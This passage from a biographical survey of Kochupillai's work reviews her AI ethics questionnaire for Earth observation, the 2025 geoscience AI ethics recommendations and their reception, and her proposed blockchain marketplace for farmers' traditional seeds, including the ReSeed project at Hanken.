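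There seems to be no evidence so far that the Skanda questionnaire helps researchers find ethical problems. A simple trial would give the questionnaire to half of a group of research teams and an ordinary list of principles to the other half, then have outside experts count the problems each team found without knowing which it had used. No such trial appears to exist. Kochupillai teaches the material in EO College's online lesson *Identifying Ethical Issues and Opportunities in AI4EO Research*. The last of its three videos applies both Western and Eastern theories to slum labelling. Other researchers have shown more interest in the duties than in Skanda. Scopus lists 59 citations for the 2022 article on the duties and six for the 2021 outline of Skanda.

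### Auditing a model or questioning a project

Engineers who want fair AI for Earth observation tend to begin with the model. If a program finds 95% of the houses in a city's rich districts but only 80% in its poor ones, an audit comparing the two figures will expose the gap, and more training images from the poor districts may close it. Audits also spell out duties that Kochupillai and her co-authors state in general terms. Honesty, for example, requires scientists to keep training and test data apart. But neighbouring patches of land look alike, so a model will score too well if its test images lie right beside its training images, even when no image is in both sets. Honest scientists can easily miss this problem, and they need a statistical method to detect it.

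Kochupillai begins with the purpose of the project. If the improved program finds 95% of the houses everywhere, it passes the audit, but it also helps a city that wants to clear a poor district find the houses there more reliably. Asking her questions could reveal that danger before anyone trains a model, although it would not show the gap of 15 percentage points. A project therefore needs both methods, and it makes sense to ask about the purpose first, since there is little point in removing a map's bias if the map should not be made.

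Kochupillai's *Ethics in data-centric AI for geosciences* (2024) raises the possibility that the search for more, better and more diverse data is a "double-edged sword". Extra images of poor districts make a model fairer to the people who live there but also subject them to closer surveillance.

### The 2025 recommendations for geoscientists

The International Union of Geological Sciences established a Commission on Geoethics in 2023, and in November 2024 the commission formed a task group on AI. Kochupillai and three colleagues published the group's results in September 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Recommendations for the Geoscience Community* (Cleverley et al., 2025). Her coauthors were Paul Cleverley of Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen; Mark Lindsay of Australia's national research agency and the University of Western Australia; and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University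 of Pretoria, who chairs UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology.

Their recommendations have eight themes:

1. responsible use
2. transparency and explainability
3. bias and fairness
4. informed consent and personal data
5. participation by affected communities
6. protection of the environment
7. integrity in science, publishing and education
8. geopolitics

Much of this extends the six duties of 2022 from satellite images to geology as a whole, with far more attention to chatbots than before. In one example, a chatbot told mineralogists about a mineral that does not exist, "Eötvösite", which it described as a phosphate with yellow-green crystals, discovered in Hungary in 1950 and found in mines in Arizona and Namibia. It gave no sources, and geoscientists had to check extensively to establish that the mineral was not real. Cleverley and colleagues therefore recommend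 systems that first retrieve documents and then link each answer to them. They warn that some of these systems answer from the model's training when the documents contain no answer, and that users need to know when this happens.

The first theme is that human rights and the environment matter more than efficiency. Geoscientists should avoid fully autonomous decisions that affect people, communities or ecosystems, and should themselves be "the guiding authority". The example given is small-scale mining, where automated reports on illegal pits may deprive poor families of their livelihoods without improving the environment, because a government may keep tolerating the mines for their contribution to the economy.

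The rule is sensible for decisions that allow time for thought, but it fits emergencies less well. An earthquake warning system may have only seconds to stop a train, so requiring a geoscientist to approve each alert would defeat its purpose. The rule is also in tension with the fifth theme, under which affected communities must have a say ("Nothing about us without us"). If villagers want to keep a mine and the geologist wants to close it, the recommendations do not settle whose judgement should prevail. They do include legal recourse and compensation when an AI system's recommendation leads to harm.

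The authors weigh AI's environmental harm against its benefits. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but AI that analyses satellite images could cut the warming effect of aircraft condensation trails by 54%. Aviation causes roughly 4% of global warming, and the trails account for 35% of that share, so the cut would amount to about 0.76% of global warming (0.04 × 0.35 × 0.54). However, the 54% comes from a Google blog post about airlines, and the calculation assumes that all of aviation could achieve the same reduction.

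### Why scientific bodies should not endorse cloud AI

Cleverley and colleagues' most contentious advice, on geopolitics, is that international scientific institutions should not lend their name, support or affiliation, even indirectly, to initiatives that use cloud-hosted AI platforms to centralise geoscience data collection.

They argue that geologists have to upload their data to use such a platform, and that the host controls that data whichever model the platform runs. The host's terms of use may promise confidentiality, but the law of the host's country can override them. Geological data can reveal where a country has critical minerals, oil or water, so it matters for national security. They conclude that an international body that endorses a platform lends its reputation to one side in a competition between states and helps that side gather other countries' data.

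The authors' advice concerns only endorsement, so individual geoscientists and institutions remain free to use any AI they like. The authors disclose that they themselves used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to search for information, check the text and suggest examples.

The argument is strong on neutrality, since a scientific union with members in rival countries has good reason not to favour one country's product. But it could disadvantage poorer institutions, which may be unable to run a large model on their own computers and might benefit from a free platform that a trusted body had examined. The paper recognises that free tools can narrow the digital divide, and proposes supporting training and fully open-source projects, in which developers release the training data and code as well as the finished model. It also reports that no fully open language model exists yet for the geosciences,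 so scientific bodies have little of that kind to support for now.

### Virtue ethics and its critics

The philosophical basis changes again, this time to virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle and concerns the character of the person who acts. The four authors phrase its central question as "What would a good and wise geoscientist do?" Virtue ethics is close to Kochupillai's interest in intentions, but it does not rely on mythology and will be more familiar to Western readers.

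Kochupillai and her co-authors acknowledge the common criticism that virtue ethics is hard to use in practice. They respond by translating it into behaviour, questions and scenarios. Integrity, for example, means disclosing any use of AI. The eight themes come with 27 questions for reflection, such as whether a geoscientist requires explicit consent before uploading a community's data. In one scenario, software mistakes an Indigenous community's rotational farming for illegal logging because its training data contained only industrial clearance, and the government then restricts the community's access to its land.

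This reply is convincing where a virtue leads to a definite rule, although people can follow the rule about disclosure without any theory of virtue. It is less convincing where researchers only have to answer whether they are acting with integrity, because a careless researcher will probably say yes as readily as a careful one. The scenarios are more useful because people learn from them to notice problems that no rule mentions.

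Cleverley and colleagues give a better answer when they recommend assessing the ethical impact and risks of every AI project in the geosciences to inform decisions to start, launch or stop it. The team should publish the assessment and its reasons where possible. Outsiders can then challenge the reasons, whatever the character of the people who gave them.

They propose that a standing body of volunteers within the commission, including lawyers and social scientists as well as geoscientists, write the template for these assessments. The body would also give independent advice on major projects, keep a register of the environmental impact of AI models, collect benchmark tests and help journals find reviewers. They justify the proposal partly by citing "repeated AI ethics failures" in the geosciences, but they mostly do not name the systems or institutions at fault, so it is hard to judge how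 serious the failures were.

### Reception and the 2026 debate

The commission's board approved the recommendations on 30 September 2025, after 16 reviewers from universities, geological surveys and scientific societies had commented on them. The European Federation of Geologists, the professional body for Europe's geologists, endorsed them in *EFG endorses AI ethics guidelines for the geoscience community*. The International Geoethics Research Infrastructure (2025), which is close to the commission, announced that several geoscience organisations had endorsed them. Endorsement requires little of a society, however, and would mean less than turning down a partnership with a cloud AI provider because of the recommendations.

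Cleverley and his co-authors (2026) summarised the recommendations for the 2026 general assembly of the European Geosciences Union. The assembly held a "Great Debate" on 7 May that took them as its starting point, according to EGU's *The ethics of using Artificial Intelligence in the Geosciences*. The convener, Jens Klump, was one of the 16 reviewers. Giuseppe Di Capua, a co-convener, had both reviewed the recommendations and sat on the board that approved them, so the debate was not an independent assessment. The IUGS Commission on Geoethics still works through task groups on particular subjects and does not appear to have set up the standing body, which leaves geoscientists without the assessment template that body was supposed to write.

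## A digital market for farmers' seeds and the professorship in Finland, 2016 to 2026

Kochupillai continued her research on seeds alongside her work on AI. In her 2016 book, she had found that Indian farmers stop saving traditional seed once they can buy improved varieties. She next studied what would make it worthwhile for farmers to keep saving traditional seed, working with Gregory Radick, a historian of science at the University of Leeds, and the Art of Living Foundation. The foundation is an international organisation that promotes yoga as well as traditional seeds and farming methods. She teaches for it as a volunteer and quotes its founder, Sri Sri Ravi Shankar, in her thesis.

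In 2016–17 the partners won funding from Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council for a nine-month project. Radick distinguishes narrow intellectual property, such as patents, from a broader kind that consists of credit. According to the University of Leeds, people can earn this credit by discovering something first or by showing that a body of knowledge is useful. The team wanted to know whether public credit could encourage farmers to improve traditional seed, since legal rights had not.

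### Interviews with farmers in four states

In *Supporting Sustainable Innovations* (2019), Natalie Kopytko, the project's postdoctoral researcher, reports on her interviews with 45 people in Punjab, Assam, Chhattisgarh and Maharashtra, 36 of them farmers. The interviews lasted from 45 minutes to three hours. Participants also ranked ten statements about seeds and ownership by how strongly they agreed. Kopytko later presented her interpretation of their views to farmers at a round table so that the farmers could correct it.

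Most farmers who had returned to traditional varieties wanted above all to protect their soil and water. A group of tribal women in Chhattisgarh had switched mainly to save money on fertiliser and other inputs. Farmers in Assam had never given up the old varieties, because the high-yielding ones produce nothing in a bad flood. Kochupillai had found that farmers exchanged seed freely, but most of Kopytko's interviewees accepted it only from a few trusted sources.

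University staff in Assam nominated a dozen farmers for India's Plant Genome Saviour awards, and three won. The winners told Kopytko that nothing had changed since, except that one of them felt more confident. Farmers at the round table preferred an open model, in which the innovator gets public credit and everyone may use the seed. BAIF, an Indian non-profit, already ran a similar scheme, which paid royalties to farmers who deposited their varieties in its seed bank and published their names.

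Kopytko chose her interviewees for variety, not at random, and about half of the farmers belonged to or worked with groups that promote traditional seed. The Art of Living Foundation had trained the farmers in Chhattisgarh. The interviews are good evidence of why committed farmers persist with traditional seed, but they can't show how many others would join them, or at what price.

### The 2019 position paper

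The round table brought 36 experts, including farmers, lawyers, academics and officials, to the foundation's headquarters in Bangalore. According to the University of Leeds' *Sustainable Seed Innovation 1.0*, the participants' biggest problem was the lack of a system for documenting seeds. Farmers wanted to name their varieties and register the names in a government portal. They proposed to record the date, quantity and parties of every exchange on paper until that was possible, so they could claim royalties later. An Indian government representative suggested that the team put its recommendations into a position paper.

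Kochupillai was the paper's lead author. The team published drafts on the SpicyIP blog for public comment in July 2019 and submitted the paper to the Indian government that year. In *Accomplishing Sustainable Seed Innovations*, Kochupillai (2019) summarises the paper's advice to the government as a "three-pronged approach" of reviving farming based on traditional ecological knowledge, redesigning agricultural education and extension services to support it, and adopting blockchain marketplaces for traditional seed.

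Kochupillai justified the first two prongs partly by claiming that traditional seeds perform badly in soil treated with chemical fertiliser. But the round table had said that research was still needed on how chemical farming affects the yields of traditional seed, along with field comparisons of the two systems. The advice to rebuild agricultural education around traditional methods therefore went further than the evidence supported. The marketplace depends less on this claim, because a breeder may want a landrace for one rare trait even if it yields poorly.

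### Seeds without owners or records

The marketplace was Kochupillai's contribution, and she told Hanken that the idea came to her at a workshop in "a Eureka moment". Plant variety protection does little for traditional seeds, even in India, where farmers can register them. Once a farmer sells a bag of seed, nobody records whether the buyer eats it, sows it or breeds from it.

Two international agreements were meant to ensure that users of genetic material share the benefits with its providers. The Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol leave the provider and the user to negotiate terms case by case. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Seed Treaty, replaces these negotiations with a standard contract for important crops. In *Incentivizing Research & Innovation with Agrobiodiversity Conserved In Situ* (2021), Kochupillai, Gallersdörfer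 and colleagues reviewed the literature on both. Under the Nagoya Protocol, countries had each signed about two benefit-sharing agreements a year. One study of the Seed Treaty found that users had received more than 3.3 million samples and shared no benefits. Kochupillai and her co-authors blame slow procedures, mistrust and the difficulty of tracing material to its source.

### Entering a seed

Kochupillai and Julia Köninger, a former research assistant on the Leeds project, give the fullest account of the proposed market in *Creating a Digital Marketplace for Agrobiodiversity and Plant Genetic Sequence Data* (2022). They illustrate it with an imaginary market for Sona Moti, an ancient emmer wheat, rich in folic acid, that the Art of Living Foundation rediscovered in Punjab.

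A farming community, helped by a non-profit, first records the wheat on the blockchain with a "packet" of know-how about growing it. The entry includes the time and the community's digital signature. Each new block contains a code computed from the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the sequence. Many parties keep copies of the record, and comparing the copies exposes the change. The community cannot later deny having made the entry, and nobody can replace its name unnoticed.

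None of this guarantees that the entry is true. The time stamp proves who registered Sona Moti first, but someone else may have grown it first. If a well-connected village registers a wheat that its neighbours developed, the blockchain will preserve the wrong origin. Kochupillai and colleagues propose that other farmers and research institutes confirm or reject each claim, with more weight given to reviewers who have a good record. This should work for claims about folic acid, which a laboratory can measure, but it will work less well for claims about a wheat's history, which may rest on the conflicting memories of two villages.

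A false entry on the blockchain cannot be removed, only followed by a correction. Kochupillai and colleagues warn that this permanence could conflict with European data protection law and even endanger farmers' lives, since a market that cuts out powerful middlemen may provoke them. Kochupillai and Köninger would therefore keep identities confidential for as long as necessary. But the farmers in Bangalore had asked for public credit, which a village cannot receive for its wheat while remaining anonymous. The designers could keep names in an ordinary database and put only a code on the blockchain, though farmers would then have to trust whoever runs the database.

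Someone has to check that each digital identity belongs to one real person or group, or a single participant could pose as hundreds. Kochupillai and colleagues suggest that a non-profit, university or local government body make the entries for farmers who lack the skills or equipment. They acknowledge that these farmers would depend entirely on the intermediary, which may also control how the money is distributed.

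### Finding it and passing it on

AI has a smaller role than blockchain. A plant breeder looking for wheat with high folic acid would use an AI search tool built on top of the record, and a farmer could use the same tool to find growing advice for similar soil. The AI matches requests to entries but cannot verify that an entry is accurate.

The breeder then accepts the community's terms, which are written as a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that acts automatically when its conditions are met. The terms may differ by buyer. A small farmer might get a first sample free, while a company pays a high fee. The contract releases the payment, and the blockchain records the transfer.

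A physical seed can become separated from its digital record. A blockchain can track a bitcoin because the coin exists only in the record, but a breeder who crosses Sona Moti with another wheat creates a new plant that carries no label. Kochupillai and Köninger accept that blockchain is poorly suited to tracing such material and would add DNA barcodes or other biological markers. This would be especially difficult for landraces, because the plants in one field differ from each other and may share most of their markers with plants in the next village.

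### Reporting back and paying the farmer

Scientists would earn points for reporting what they learn about the seed, whether or not their findings confirm the farmers' claims. Users who got the seed outside the system could not claim points. The points are a sensible reward for a university laboratory that has measured folic acid and wants to publish anyway, but a company that has bred a profitable variety would have to pay royalties if it reported honestly.

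Suppose the points are worth *P*, the royalty is *R*, and a company that hides its use of the seed has a probability *d* of being caught and fined *F*. Reporting pays only if

P + dF > R.

With points worth €5,000, a royalty of €100,000 and a fine of €500,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 19%. The system would therefore collect many modest findings but could miss the few valuable ones unless the biological markers work well.

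The main proposed solution is to make points worth more. SpicyIP's *The Sustainable Seed Innovations Project* (2019) sets out a possible "biodiversity tax" on companies that sell uniform seed, fertiliser or pesticide. Companies could avoid the tax by acquiring points from farmers and researchers, so even those with no interest in landraces would have a reason to want points. But companies might pass the tax on in the price of seed, and most Indian farmers who buy improved seed are smallholders too.

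The last step is payment. A smart contract could send the community a lump sum from a research buyer, a royalty whenever someone sells seed multiplied from Sona Moti or a variety bred from it, and the price of each bag that consumers buy. Farmers could also exchange points for cash from public funds that already exist under Indian law.

Critics of blockchain are usually thinking of Bitcoin's electricity consumption, and Kochupillai and Köninger answer them convincingly. Bitcoin's computers compete to solve puzzles for the right to add a block. A network of approved members does not need that competition, and Kochupillai and Köninger prefer points to a cryptocurrency. But they weaken their case by also suggesting that the public might buy and trade "Sona Moti coins" to fund research, in a chapter that warns about the volatility of cryptocurrencies.

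### Whether the market needs a blockchain

Kochupillai and colleagues conclude that a blockchain network like theirs still needs trusted bodies to admit members and check quality, even though removing the middleman is one of blockchain's main attractions. If farmers have to trust a university to do this, the university could also keep the record in an ordinary database, with the same search tool and royalties. Blockchain would add one safeguard by preventing any single keeper from secretly changing past records. This is worth having where farmers distrust the people who would run the database, but probably not worth much elsewhere.

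CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, has now produced some evidence on the simpler alternative. Van Etten, Beushausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can the digital long tail effect in farmers' markets increase crop diversity*, tested an online version of a farmers' market in Turrialba, Costa Rica, to see whether a website could sell neglected crops that few shoppers look for, much as online bookshops sell obscure titles. The developers built it with WordPress, a common tool for making websites, and trained farmers to set up virtual stalls, choose their own prices and deal directly with customers. Users liked it in a short pilot. The pilot suggests that connecting small producers with buyers requires no blockchain, but it did not test the hardest part of Kochupillai's design, because the site sold food and nobody had to trace what buyers later did with it.

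Van Etten and colleagues also warn that platforms tend to concentrate control over data and that their algorithms can make some products invisible. An AI search tool for seeds could similarly hide a village whose entry is short or badly translated. Van Etten and colleagues cite work with Andean potato farmers who grow many varieties partly to preserve their way of life, and whose ideas about owning data may differ from a designer's. Some farmers' groups in Bangalore likewise opposed selling seed and preferred to give it away. The system could record gifts as well as sales, but it would have less to offer people who don't want to be paid.

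### The fit with treaties and seed law

The Seed Treaty requires users to share benefits only if they obtain intellectual property rights over what they develop. Kochupillai and Köninger want to extend this duty to other uses, and to cover knowledge of soil microbes and "digital sequence information", the genetic data that a company can use without handling a seed. They also want India to let farmers' groups sell seed under their own brand. European law has already moved in their direction, since a 2018 regulation on organic farming allows the sale of seed that is neither uniform nor stable.

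The Seed Treaty is a deeper problem for the market. It gives breeders access to the crops it covers without requiring anyone to track individual samples, because its drafters wanted breeders to get seed quickly from public collections. National law largely governs seed still growing on farms, so a traced market could exist alongside the treaty. But breeders have little reason to use that market if they can get a similar wheat from a seed bank with no duty to report back to a particular village. The market will probably do best with landraces that no seed bank holds, or with know-how that only the farmers have.

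### ReSeed and the move to Hanken

In July 2023 the European Research Council awarded Kochupillai a starting grant to develop the idea, according to the IEAI. The European Union's project database, CORDIS, lists a host institution in Munich for the project, called ReSeed. Kochupillai then looked for a new institution and chose Hanken, where the project runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2030. She has also been on the adjunct faculty of Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna, since October 2024.

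Hanken says ReSeed's goal is a technical specification that the team will develop and test, which is narrower than the description "digital farmers' market" may suggest. The researchers will first ask suppliers and buyers of traditional seed which features and incentives they want, evidence that the earlier papers lacked. They also intend to show that the market can fit into international rules with "minimal legal amendments", which will be hard to reconcile with the changes listed in the 2022 chapter.

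Kochupillai leads a team of four: K. Kareoja, D. Bank, R. Kumari and P. Andhe. Bank, who trained in development and rural innovation, is helping design the governance model and ethics guidelines, with attention to voluntary participation, privacy and democratic decisions. ReSeed does not appear to have published any findings yet.

Kochupillai's subjects at Hanken are intellectual property law, AI and the law, and interdisciplinary research methods. The school scheduled her inaugural lecture for 26 February 2026 under the provisional title "Bridging Inner and Outer Sustainability". She uses "inner sustainability" to mean, roughly, a person's mental wellbeing, which she believes affects how ethically people make decisions.

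She had acted on this belief in Munich, where she often taught students and staff the SKY Campus Happiness Program, which combines yoga-based breathing techniques, emotional intelligence and leadership training. With a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, she has since developed a course on mental health and yoga philosophy that she hopes to offer at Hanken. She calls the connection between wellbeing and ethical decisions "a totally new field of study", and Bank will explore it within ReSeed, with a focus on the environment. A survey might well find that contented farmers take better care of their land, but taking care of the land could be what makes them content, or a good income could explain both. Kopytko's interviews are a reason for caution, because the women in Chhattisgarh gave up chemicals mainly because it saved them money.
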